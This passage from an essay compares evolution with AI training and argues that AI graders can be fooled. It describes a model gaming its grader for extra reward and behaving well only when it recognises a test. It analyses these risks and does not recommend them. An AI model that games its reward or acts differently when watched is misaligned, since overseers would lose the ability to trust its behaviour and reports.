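| Selection counted real descendants, while developers reward what a grader observes | Hurts, because a model can satisfy the grader in the wrong way |
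| A model may recognise that it is in a test | Hurts, because it can behave well only there |
| Evolution could afford to lose any individual | Hurts, if one failure of a powerful AI could be a disaster |

The directness Pope emphasises is an advantage for language models, but a direct method depends on measuring the right thing as much as Muir's hen breeding did.

The most important disadvantage of AI training may be that its grader can be fooled. Animals often deceive each other, as when a cuckoo chick fools a warbler, but a gene can't spread by only appearing to leave copies of itself. An AI's reward depends on how people or other programs rate its work. When those ratings are wrong, training reinforces the behaviour that was wrongly rewarded, and more capable models are better at finding those errors.

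Two explanations for the missing desire for fitness, that the concept was absent and that it was hard to locate, therefore matter less for AI. But the explanation that a proxy can work at least as well as the real target still applies in training. A model that wants to satisfy the grader will get the same reward as one that wants to help people whenever the grader judges correctly, and more when the grader makes a mistake that the model can exploit.
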